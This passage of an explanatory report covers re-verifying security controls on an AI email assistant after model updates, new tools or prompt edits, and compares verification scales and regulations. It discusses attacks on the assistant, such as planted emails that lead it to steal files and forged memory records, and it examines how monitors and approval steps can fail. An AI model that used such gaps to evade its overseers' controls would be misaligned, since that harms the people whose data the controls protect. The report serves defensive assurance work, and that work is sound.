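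Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme is an untested proposal. He describes the table as illustrative defaults that organisations can tighten, and the only software for it is a demonstration script. Nobody has measured how often the register would clear a control that a change had broken.

### Where the register could miss something

If a control's record declares no dependencies, the scheme requires a retest after any change larger than a patch. An incomplete record is more dangerous than an empty one, because once a record lists some dependencies, changes to anything it omits don't trigger a retest. Suppose the classifier's record lists the classifier's own model and instructions but omits the assistant's model, which writes the plans that the classifier reads. After a major update to the assistant's model, the team would find no dependency on it in the record and keep a result that may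 no longer be true.

Srivastava also doesn't define patch, minor and major. It is safer to classify a change by what it could alter than by its version number or the length of the edit, and to choose the larger class when in doubt. For example, the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 looks small, but attacks on computer use were far more successful against 4.8.

Small changes can also add up. Under the table's rules, ten patches in a row to a relevant component don't trigger a review. Srivastava says the register doesn't model this, and recommends that organisations set a limit on accumulated change. They can do this by comparing each new version with the configuration recorded at the last test, instead of with the previous release. Ten patches may then count as a minor or major change.

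### Three changes to the email assistant

Neither Schneider nor Srivastava gives a rule for lowering a verification level after a change. The rule here combines Schneider's labels with Srivastava's four outcomes, and no organisation is known to have tried it. The team keeps separate records for a control's design review, lab test and drill, because each depends on different things. If a change invalidates a record, the control falls to the highest level whose record still holds. If a record needs a retest, the control keeps its label but gets a deadline for the retest. The label also stays during a review, unless the reviewer finds a problem.

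The labels on the live system drop only if a change goes live before the team has finished testing it. If the team can delay the change, it tests the change on a copy, and the live system keeps its labels. The team can't always delay a change, because a provider may retire the old model or update it without notice.

In this example, the first change is a major update to the assistant's model. The second adds a tool that shares an employee's calendar with other people, which counts as major because the tool can send data outside the company. The third rewords the system prompt, which now tells the assistant to keep its plans and replies short, and counts as minor. The classifier runs on a separate model that stays the same, and ordinary code determines the current task.

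Before each change, the tool-scope restriction is end-to-end validated and every other control is lab-validated. The table shows what the team must do after each change and which level each control holds on the new version until that work is finished.

| Control | Major model update | Calendar-sharing tool | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Content scan | Review whether the stored attacks still suit the new model. Lab-validated | Review whether calendar entries bring in text that skips the scan. Lab-validated for email only | Nothing to do. Lab-validated |
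| 2. Provenance and trust filter | Same review as for the scan. Lab-validated | Retest with calendar entries written by outsiders. Lab-validated until the deadline, for email and documents only | Nothing to do. Lab-validated |
| 3. Goal-lock classifier | Invalid: test on plans written by the new model. **Design-reviewed** | Retest with plans that share a calendar. Lab-validated until the deadline | Retest with plans written under the new prompt. Lab-validated until the deadline |
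| 4. Tool-scope restriction | Drill invalid: repeat it. **Lab-validated** | All records invalid: review the new permissions, then repeat the lab test and drill. **Assumed** | Review the drill. End-to-end validated |
| 5. Recipient list | Nothing to do. Lab-validated | Nothing to do for email. Lab-validated | Nothing to do. Lab-validated |
| 5. Network gateway | Review the boundary cases. Lab-validated | Review whether the gateway can see what the tool shares. Lab-validated | Nothing to do. Lab-validated |
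| 5. Human approval | Retest with messages written by the new model. Lab-validated until the deadline | Retest with hidden sharing requests. Lab-validated until the deadline | Review a sample of approval screens. Lab-validated |

Eight of the 21 entries require a new test. The other 13 need a review or nothing at all.

After **the model update**, the team should test the classifier on fresh plans written by the new model, just as the old model wrote plans for the first lab test. Reusing the 300 stored plans would give roughly the old result, because the classifier hasn't changed, and the team would learn nothing about the new model. The legitimate plans need replacing too.

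The tool-scope restriction falls only one verification level. Its lab test sends a file request directly to the restriction, so the result doesn't depend on the model. But in the drill, the old model wrote the requests, and a new one may attempt the theft differently.

The team could skip the boundary messages for the recipient list, but it might as well send them, because a failure would show that the declared dependencies were wrong.

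The approval test is the slow one. Doubling the share of seeded thefts would halve the 12 weeks, at the risk that reviewers notice.

Even with the lower labels, the company has a reasonable case for running the new model in the meantime. The tool-scope restriction and the recipient list both have lab results that don't depend on the model, and either one should stop files from reaching an unknown address. The case is weaker if the attacker has taken over a business partner's account, because that address is on the list.

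**The calendar tool** didn't exist when the team ran the tests, so no old record names it as a dependency. Searching the register for the tool by name would show no effect on any control. The table above has more useful entries only because the records list the assistant's set of tools as a component, so adding a tool counts as a change.

The change requires a new control as well as retests of the five old ones. The calendar vendor's servers do the sharing, so neither the mail service nor the gateway can check who receives the data. The attack tree needs a new node for this exit, and the node's control, such as a list of outside addresses that the calendar service will share with, starts at "assumed".

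The company shouldn't switch the tool on before the tests are finished, even where the table gives a deadline. The tool expands authority, and under Srivastava's rules, evidence that awaits a retest can't support such an expansion.

The team should also check what else the tool can do. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, recommends judging an agent's risk by every action it could plausibly reach through its tools and credentials if a control failed. If the calendar permission also lets the assistant edit meetings or open attached files, the test should cover those actions.

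**The reworded prompt** triggers more or less re-verification depending on how the change log labels it. If the developer logs it as a minor change, the classifier must be retested, because shorter plans give the classifier less to read. If the developer logs it as a patch, the classifier is only reviewed and no other control is checked. The developer who chooses the label may well be the one who wants to ship the edit. A fixed rule would help, for example that only corrections that leave every instruction intact count as patches, and any edit about tools, trust or approval counts as major.

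### What official rules require

Official texts also distinguish between ordinary and significant changes, but they draw the line in different places and give different people the decision.

NIST SP 800-53 is the catalogue of security requirements for US federal systems. Its requirement CM-3 tells an organisation to review proposed changes, consider their security impact when approving or rejecting them, and keep a record. An enhancement, CM-3(2), also requires the organisation to test, validate and document a change before completing its roll-out. CM-4, reproduced in NIST Mapper's *Impact Analyses (CM-4)*, requires the organisation to analyse a change's possible security and privacy effects before making it. CM-4 applies to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

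CM-4 has two enhancements. According to Open Security Architecture, the first applies to high-impact systems and requires the organisation to analyse changes in a separate test environment before they reach the live system. The second applies to moderate- and high-impact systems and requires the organisation to verify, after a change, that the "impacted controls" are correctly in place, work as intended and produce the desired outcome. NIST thus requires retesting only for the controls a change has affected, and leaves the organisation to work out which those are.

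The second enhancement's requirement says "system changes", and a new model clearly changes the system, even if the update happens on a provider's servers and the customer installs nothing. Someone could argue otherwise from NIST's comment on the enhancement, included in STIG Viewer's *Verification of Controls*, because it refers to installing changed code in the live system. The latest release of the catalogue, 5.2.0 of August 2025, didn't alter CM-3 or CM-4, according to the list of changes in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020).

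**The European standard EN 304 223** is specific to AI. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to the UK government's voluntary code of practice and to guidelines from British and American cyber agencies. The standards body ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw anything that conflicted.

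In ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, which matters a good deal for changes:

- Developers *should* treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again (provision 5.4.1-2).
- Developers and operators *shall* rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use (5.2.3-3).
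- They *shall* analyse the threats that arise when someone adds or updates a setting (5.1.3-1.1).
- Operators *shall* tell users before they update a model (5.2.3-4).
- Developers *should* keep a log of changes to system prompts (5.2.4-3).

The standard doesn't define "major". A company that builds an email assistant on a rented model would probably count as both developer and operator, so it would have to do its own evaluation of the new model and couldn't rely only on the provider's tests. The threat analysis is required for the reworded prompt if the prompt counts as a setting, but a new security test is at most recommended.

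FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has moved the decision from the customer to the provider. Its older guidance uses NIST's definition of a significant change, one likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Providers used to need government permission for such changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that they could instead adopt an optional notification-based process, and described the old requirement as a major reason companies built separate government versions of their services.

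Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the provider sorts each significant change into a category. Routine recurring changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice. After an adaptive change, the provider has 10 business days to notify the agencies that use the service. For a transformative change, the provider must give notice at least 30 business days before starting, again at least 10 business days before starting, and within 5 business days after both completing the change and verifying it. If a change would move the whole service to another certification class, the provider needs a new assessment.

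Two of FedRAMP's examples concern AI. Adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose federal customer data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects customer data differently, for instance through a new third-party service, is transformative. If a provider sold the email assistant to agencies, the model update would probably be adaptive, the calendar tool might be transformative, and the reworded prompt would probably be routine.

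An agency could then use the new model for two weeks before it hears about the change that invalidated the classifier's lab test. The old system had its own security drawback, because providers had to wait for permission even to make improvements. Providers have been able to adopt the 2026 rules since 4 July 2026. From 1 January 2027, they must follow them to keep a certification, subject to a grace period.

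**PCI DSS**, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to the email assistant only if the assistant handles card data or could affect the systems that do. According to The Art of Service, requirement 6.5.2 in version 4.0 is to confirm the standard's controls after a significant change.

**The EU AI Act** requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. A company that makes such a change to somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and ETSI warns operators that changing a system can make them providers under the Act. After an amendment in July 2026, the duties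 for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An ordinary email assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that a company uses to screen job applicants could be.

| Rules | Which changes count | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | All changes need an analysis, but only affected controls need verification | The organisation that runs the system |
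| EN 304 223 | "Major" updates, without a definition, and any new or updated setting | The developer or operator |
| FedRAMP | Changes likely to affect security substantively, sorted by type | The cloud provider, which must keep records for FedRAMP to inspect |
| EU AI Act | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, and changes of purpose | The company making the change, subject to later checks by the authorities |

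In all four, the organisation making the first judgement may want the change to go ahead quickly. FedRAMP at least requires the provider to explain its choice of category and name the person who approved the change. An internal change log could easily record both.

None of these texts specifies which tests to repeat when a prompt changes or an agent gets a new tool. Burugupalli and colleagues found the same gap when they compared regulations and standards for AI in drug development. Those documents were broadly consistent on the need for change control, but they didn't set minimum requirements for controlling changes to an agent's orchestration (how its steps, tools and handoffs fit together).

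### Expiry dates

Evidence can become outdated without a recorded change, because attackers improve and providers may alter a model without announcing it. Giving evidence an expiry date limits how long this can go unnoticed. NIST requires organisations to reassess their controls and renew a system's permission to operate, but lets them choose how often.

Srivastava suggests retesting controls on the most dangerous attack paths every month and letting permission to operate last at most 90 days. For the least dangerous paths, both periods are a year. Paths that lead to irreversible harm never rank below the second of his four tiers, which has quarterly retests and a limit of 180 days. The email path belongs in at least the second tier, because nobody can recall a stolen document. If the company also places a leak in the top two of his four consequence classes, outdated evidence alone moves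 the path to the first tier. Like his impact table, these intervals are illustrative and don't come from data.

With quarterly retests, the 12-week approval test would run almost continuously, so the team might as well keep a few seeded messages in the queue permanently and review the running total every quarter.

### Emergency changes

If attackers are already using planted emails to steal files, nobody should wait a week for test results before fixing the vulnerability. FedRAMP lets a provider make even a transformative change during an emergency without following the notification rules first, but the provider must afterwards supply all the usual information and complete the appropriate assessment.

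Suppose the email team blocks all outgoing attachments within an hour of discovering the attack. The block starts at the "assumed" level. Srivastava treats every intervention as a new claim that needs its own evidence, even a restriction that sounds safer. The team can at least send one test message with an attachment and another with a calendar invitation, since an emergency rule may well block only the first.

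Restoring an earlier version is often better than writing a new safeguard under pressure, and ETSI recommends that operators make sure they can restore a known good state. The earlier version's test results apply again only if the operator restores the whole recorded configuration, including the model. Restoring old software doesn't remove planted text from the mailbox or the assistant's memory.

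### Who can accept outdated evidence

Sometimes an organisation has to choose between running a system on outdated evidence and switching it off. For US federal systems, NIST gives this decision to a senior official, who must explicitly accept the risk and is accountable for it. The official has to be a federal employee, though NIST notes that other organisations may have similar arrangements. NIST is stricter about essential systems that pass data on to others, and requires the exchange to stop when nobody can verify the controls further along the chain.

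Srivastava says that whoever approves a high-consequence system should not own the business case or have run the evaluation. Any exception needs a reason, a named approver and an end date, and it doesn't change the status of the evidence. A senior manager can allow the email assistant to run while the classifier is only "design-reviewed", but can't relabel the classifier "lab-validated".

If evidence on a high-consequence claim has expired or become invalid, he also lets the approver allow only restricted operation, and only if a tested control outside the model still blocks the attack path. If the only barrier fails its retest, the system stops.

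After a forced model update, the head of security might allow the email assistant to run for two weeks, only to summarize email, with sending to outside addresses switched off. They would name the tool-scope restriction as the control that blocks the attack path and cite its lab test. If nobody retests the classifier in that time, the permission ends and somebody has to decide again using the evidence available then.

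## How the five levels compare with other assurance scales

Moving a control down a level after a change makes sense only if the levels have an order. The first three do: a test is normally better evidence than a review, and a review is better than nothing. Above that the order is doubtful, because Schneider's labels combine the answers to three questions:

- How did the team get its evidence (by analysis, by a test, or not at all)?
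- How much of the system did it examine (one control or a whole path)?
- Did it repeat the work on later versions?

A control with some evidence can have any of eight combinations of answers, and a control with no evidence is a ninth case. The five labels cover all nine cases, with "design-reviewed" covering four and "regression-tested" covering two.

### Two controls that the labels can't rank

Suppose the team tests the email assistant's content scan by itself on ten releases, and it passes every time. The team tests the tool-scope restriction once, in a drill along the whole email path. The scan is "regression-tested", and the restriction is "end-to-end validated", which is one level lower.

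The scan's record is better for judging whether the next release is likely to break a control, while the drill's is better for judging whether a planted email can lead to stolen files. Neither record ranks above the other. This kind of ranking is called a partial order, and in it one record ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every question and better on at least one.

The problem becomes practical when a company requires every control on a dangerous path to be at least "end-to-end validated". The content scan would qualify, even though nobody has tested it in the assembled system.

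There is still a good case for a single label. An attack tree may have dozens of nodes, and one label on each lets a manager see in seconds which controls nobody has tested. Schneider's main complaint was that teams don't test at all, and the order of the top two labels hardly matters for that problem. A single label is also more likely to be filled in, since people tend to leave long forms half empty.

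The alternative is to record the answers separately. The entries for the two controls could read "tested alone, ten releases" and "tested on the email path, one release", which are barely longer than the labels. Other fields have done something similar. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), by a group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, rates autonomous spacecraft technology on two dimensions, readiness and trust. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) uses two hierarchies of evidence about bias in AI systems, one for whether the system works as designed and one for whether it is reliable where people use it.

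Separate entries don't produce a ranking, so somebody has to decide which gap to close first. A team can reasonably use the single label to colour the tree and the separate entries to make decisions. The company's rule would then require a test along the path on the current version, without mentioning a level.

### What other scales put in order

Older scales also use one number or name, but they rank different things.

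| Scale | What it grades | Lowest level | Highest level | What increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider's verification levels | A security control | Assumed | Regression-tested | Kind of evidence, extent of the test and number of versions |
| Technology readiness levels, 1 to 9 | A technology or system | Basic principles observed and reported | Successful operation in the intended environment | Realism of the thing tested and of its surroundings |
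| Common Criteria, EAL1 to EAL7 | The evaluation of an IT product | Functionally tested | Formally verified design and tested | Depth and rigour of the evaluation |
| SOC 2, Type 1 and Type 2 | A service provider's controls | Design described | Operation tested over a period | Whether the auditor checked the controls in use |
| R-BED control levels, L0 to L3 | A safeguard | Present | Verified | Review, then measurement, then independent confirmation |
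| Verification Autonomy Levels, L0 to L5 | A method of checking | A model vouches for itself | Every property checked completely, which is impossible | What a passing verdict guarantees |

NASA first described **technology readiness levels (TRLs)** in the 1980s. According to NASA, engineers assign a level by determining what was demonstrated and under what conditions. The closest match to "lab-validated" is level 4, which *Data Readiness Levels* (2017) gives as "component and/or breadboard validation in laboratory environment". (A breadboard is a rough working model, originally of an electrical circuit.) At level 9, the technology is part of a product that has worked in its intended environment, according to *Appendix VIII* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

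Schneider's scale has no level for success in live use, and he may be right to omit it. A successful flight is strong evidence that a spacecraft works, because conditions in space don't change in response to its design. But an email assistant that runs for a year without a known theft may have met no competent attacker, or may have lost files without anybody noticing.

TRLs also combine several measures. *The Habitable Worlds Observatory Technology Development Plan* (2026), for a future space telescope, defines them in a table with separate columns for the fidelity of the analysis, the fidelity of the build, the level of integration and the environment. NASA keeps the single number and shows what goes into it, which would also work for controls.

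NASA gives a system the lowest TRL of any of its parts, which is sensible for a spacecraft that needs all of them. The same rule would not suit an attack path in Schneider's method, because one control that always holds blocks the path, whatever labels the other controls have.

NASA also lowers the level of proven equipment when engineers reuse it in a different architecture or environment. The equipment drops to TRL 5, even if it was at 9, until analysis or further tests justify a higher level. The National Academies' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* treats upgrades similarly, so a new engine for a reusable launch vehicle does not inherit the vehicle's level 9. For the email assistant, a comparable default would cap every control at "lab-validated" after a change to the system around it. This is cruder than tracking what each test depends on, but a team can apply it even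 if nobody recorded the dependencies.

A security team shouldn't adopt TRLs as they are, though. *SMART* (2022), which adapts them to European cybersecurity rules, reports that they brought little benefit when other industries used them unchanged.

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. At the lowest assurance level, EAL1, evaluators test the product's functions. EAL4 requires the developer to have "methodically designed, tested and reviewed" the product, and EAL7, the highest level, requires a design verified by mathematical proof. A developer therefore can't reach EAL7 by repeating ordinary tests.

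The result applies to the security functions listed in a document called the security target. A product can earn a high level for a narrow list, just as a control can pass every test of a weak claim. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) similarly argues that these levels grade the evaluation process and don't show who decided what the evaluators should check, or on what basis.

**SOC 2** is a type of audit report that cloud companies give their customers. According to Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Type 1 describes the design of the controls, and Type 2 tests whether they operated over time. Type 1 is close to "design-reviewed". Type 2 has no exact counterpart, because a control can operate routinely and still fail under attack. For example, an auditor might sample 40 outgoing emails from the assistant and find an approval on file for each. This would show that people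 used the approval step for months, which a one-day drill can't show, but not whether they would have approved an email used for theft.

**R-BED**, Srivastava's framework, is the closest to Schneider's scale because it also grades individual safeguards in AI systems. Srivastava defines four cumulative levels:

- **L0, Present:** the control exists and is on record.
- **L1, Designed:** reviewers have confirmed that enforcement lies outside the model's judgement, that the model can't route around it, and that it fails safe.
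- **L2, Observed:** the control's measured effectiveness meets thresholds that the team set in advance, using the unfavourable end of the confidence interval.
- **L3, Verified:** an independent party has verified the evidence of effectiveness.

L0 requires a control to exist, whereas an "assumed" control may be only a note on a diagram. L1 is stricter than "design-reviewed" because the design has to pass the review. Srivastava's definition of L2 includes the pass mark. The goal-lock classifier would reach L2 with the 300-plan lab test but would stay at L1 with the 40-plan test, because that test left its claim unresolved.

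A lab test and a path-level drill can both earn L2, so the level alone doesn't show whether anyone tested the control in the assembled system. R-BED also has no level for repeated tests, and instead handles change through expiry dates and rules for invalidating evidence. This avoids ranking repetition above everything else, but readers have to check the level and the evidence's validity separately.

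**Verification Autonomy Levels** rank verification methods by what a passing verdict guarantees and where the standard behind it came from. At L0, a language model declares its own work correct. At L1, a fixed rule checks the work, and at L2, the check uses an independent source of truth, such as a known answer or a measurement. An L3 method can decide every case of one property within stated limits. L4 does so for a whole domain, and L5 would do so for everything.

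The important step is from L2 to L3. In one of Yin's experiments, a system proposed the answer 2 to a maths problem whose full answer was 0 and 2. Substituting 2 confirmed that it worked, but checking the proposed answer could not reveal the missing 0. An attack test has the same limit, because it covers only the attacks somebody thought of. Yin's security example is PPMF, a defence that checks where the entries in an agent's memory came from. It stopped every tested attack while its records were intact, but when 10% of the confirmation records were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

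If the goal-lock classifier and the mail service's recipient check have both passed their lab tests, they get the same label on Schneider's scale. On Yin's scale, a classifier that relies on a language model's judgement would probably be L0. The recipient check resembles the parameter sandbox that Yin puts at L3, because ordinary code can compare any address with the list. It would get L3 even if its developer had forgotten to switch it on, because Yin's levels describe what a type of control could guarantee. Someone still has to test whether a particular control works.

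### Scales for security programmes and attacks

Some scales with similar names don't grade controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) rates a company's whole AI security programme in 12 areas, including governance, model security and incident response. Its five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. The alliance says the model doesn't assess whether a particular AI project is secure. A company at level 4 could have an email assistant whose controls are all "assumed", and a small firm with no formal programme could have tested its assistant thoroughly.

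The alliance also advises most organisations not to aim for level 5 in most areas, because the extra security often isn't worth the cost. The same reasoning applies to controls, so a node that leads only to minor harm may not need a drill.

MITRE ATLAS grades the evidence for attacks as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, so a higher grade is worse for the defender. Schneider points out that these grades don't measure severity.

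The design assurance levels in DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, run from A to E and grade how serious a failure would be. They are useful for deciding how much evidence a developer needs, but not for recording how much there is.

### Who ran the test

Schneider does not specify in any of the five definitions who produces the evidence. The developer who wrote the classifier's instructions could also write the 300 attack plans, judge the results and award the label. Any disguise that developer didn't think of would then be missing from both the instructions and the test.

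Saleme makes this objection to a maturity model from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The model rates companies on how they deploy AI agents and how well they govern them. In Saleme's hypothetical example, two companies that both claim kill switches and continuous monitoring get the same rating, even though one relies on its own red team's word and the other has been independently assessed and has published reproducible evidence.

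Saleme proposes recording the class of evidence, from E1 (reading the documentation) to E5 (showing that separate contexts stay isolated, with positive and negative controls), and limiting each claim to what its class can support. For example, a payment service's refusal at the point of entry doesn't show what happens when payments are settled, and a rejection message from the email assistant's mail service is weaker evidence than an empty test inbox. The classes are useful, but they describe what the tester observed, not who the tester was, so a developer could produce E5 evidence alone. Saleme's safeguard is that an outsider can repeat the test.

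Srivastava records the tester directly, with four independence levels:

- **I0:** the team that builds or operates the system assesses itself.
- **I1:** a separate team in the same reporting line does the assessment.
- **I2:** an independent function in the organisation, with its own reporting line, does it.
- **I3:** an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome does it.

Srivastava keeps the I levels separate from the control levels because the I levels describe who produced the evidence and the control levels describe what it establishes. An outside expert who only reads the design produces I3 evidence for an L1 control, while a developer who carefully measures a bypass rate produces I0 evidence for an L2 control. Combining the two scales would require deciding whether the outside expert's design review ranks above the developer's measurement.

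The separation is incomplete because L3 requires verification by an I2 or I3 party. A team that tests its own classifier with 3,000 plans instead of 300 gets a more precise result but stays at L2. Srivastava expects L3 for a control that a high-consequence claim relies on, but he accepts L2. He refuses to authorise a system on I0 evidence alone when high-consequence harm is possible.

I3 may be hard to find, because a testing firm that hopes to win next year's contract arguably depends on keeping its customer satisfied. An outside tester can also run a flawed test. Irregular's exercises, for example, had an open internet connection. Srivastava himself says that independence doesn't make evidence correct.

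He hypothesizes, but hasn't tested, that independent testers find failures that a team's own tests miss. His invented example of a refund agent doesn't help settle this. In the example, the building team sees no failures in 25 attempts, which leaves the claim being tested unresolved, and an independent reviewer sees none in 60, which supports it. But the team added a control between the two tests, and 60 attempts without a failure would have given the building team the same confidence interval as the reviewer.

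Adding the tester to the email assistant's records takes a few words: "tested on the email path, one release, by the internal audit team".

### Do raters agree, and do higher levels mean fewer failures?

Verification levels are of little use if people assign different levels to the same control. Schneider reports no test of whether people agree on his five levels. One of Srivastava's hypotheses concerns agreement between reviewers on the status of evidence, but nobody has tested this hypothesis either, and it doesn't cover his control levels.

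Yin has tested agreement, though only with language models as raters. He measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. After he spelled out the rules for borderline cases, pairs of models reached 0.77 to 0.84 on 48 to 54 verification schemes. Agreement between a model and Yin was 0.445 under the first version of the rules and 0.549 and 0.434 under later ones, so clearer rules didn't reliably bring the models closer to his ratings. Yin says agreement among models shows only that the procedure is reproducible, and that a test with independent human raters is still needed.

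In a separate exercise, two models rated 22 defences for AI agents and agreed on 20. One of the two disagreements was between L0 and L2, so one model found an objective basis for the defence's decisions and the other did not.

The best figures at hand for agreement between human raters concern a different kind of scale. In *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026), three senior architects at a Chinese securities firm rated how ready 127 IT tasks were for AI. A one-day workshop raised their agreement, measured by kappa, from 0.65 to 0.82. In the main study they reached 0.80 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, and a repeat across three organisations gave 0.73. Rating security controls is a different task, but a day of practice is probably worthwhile there too.

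TRLs have long been in use, but INCOSE's *NASA technology readiness level assessment using a model based systems engineering framework* still describes TRL assessment as "often inconsistently applied", though its abstract gives no figures. NASA says that terms such as "relevant environment" mean different things to different engineers, and that judgement calls remain even after a team has agreed on definitions. Schneider's "controlled conditions" and "multiple system versions" are at least as open to interpretation. A team can check its consistency by having two people label the same controls separately and compare their answers.

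Even if raters agree, a higher level might not mean fewer failures. Yin's work comes closest to testing this. Before looking at the results, he wrote 16 predictions of how particular defences would behave and which attacks would break them. He reports on 12, of which ten were right. In the other two, he had to change the level he had given the defence. Five later predictions, on another benchmark, were all right. This is promising, but he wrote the scale, the predictions and the assessment himself, and he doesn't account for four of the original predictions.

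The predictions also concern how a defence fails rather than how often. In Yin's experiment, the parameter sandbox (L3) let through more of the fixed attacks than the confirmation gate (L1/L2). This doesn't contradict Yin, who says a level isn't a measure of reliability, but it means his levels shouldn't be read as a ranking of defences by safety.

For TRLs, GAO's *TRA Guide* compares products that used mature technologies with products that used immature ones on cost and schedule, but not on resistance to attack.

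No published study appears to have compared Schneider's levels with later break-ins. A simple count could mislead, because teams that follow his advice test the most exposed controls first, and those controls also attract the most attacks. Well-tested controls might therefore have more break-ins than untested ones, even if every test had helped. Researchers would need to compare controls that face similar attackers and find a way to detect break-ins that the companies themselves hadn't noticed.
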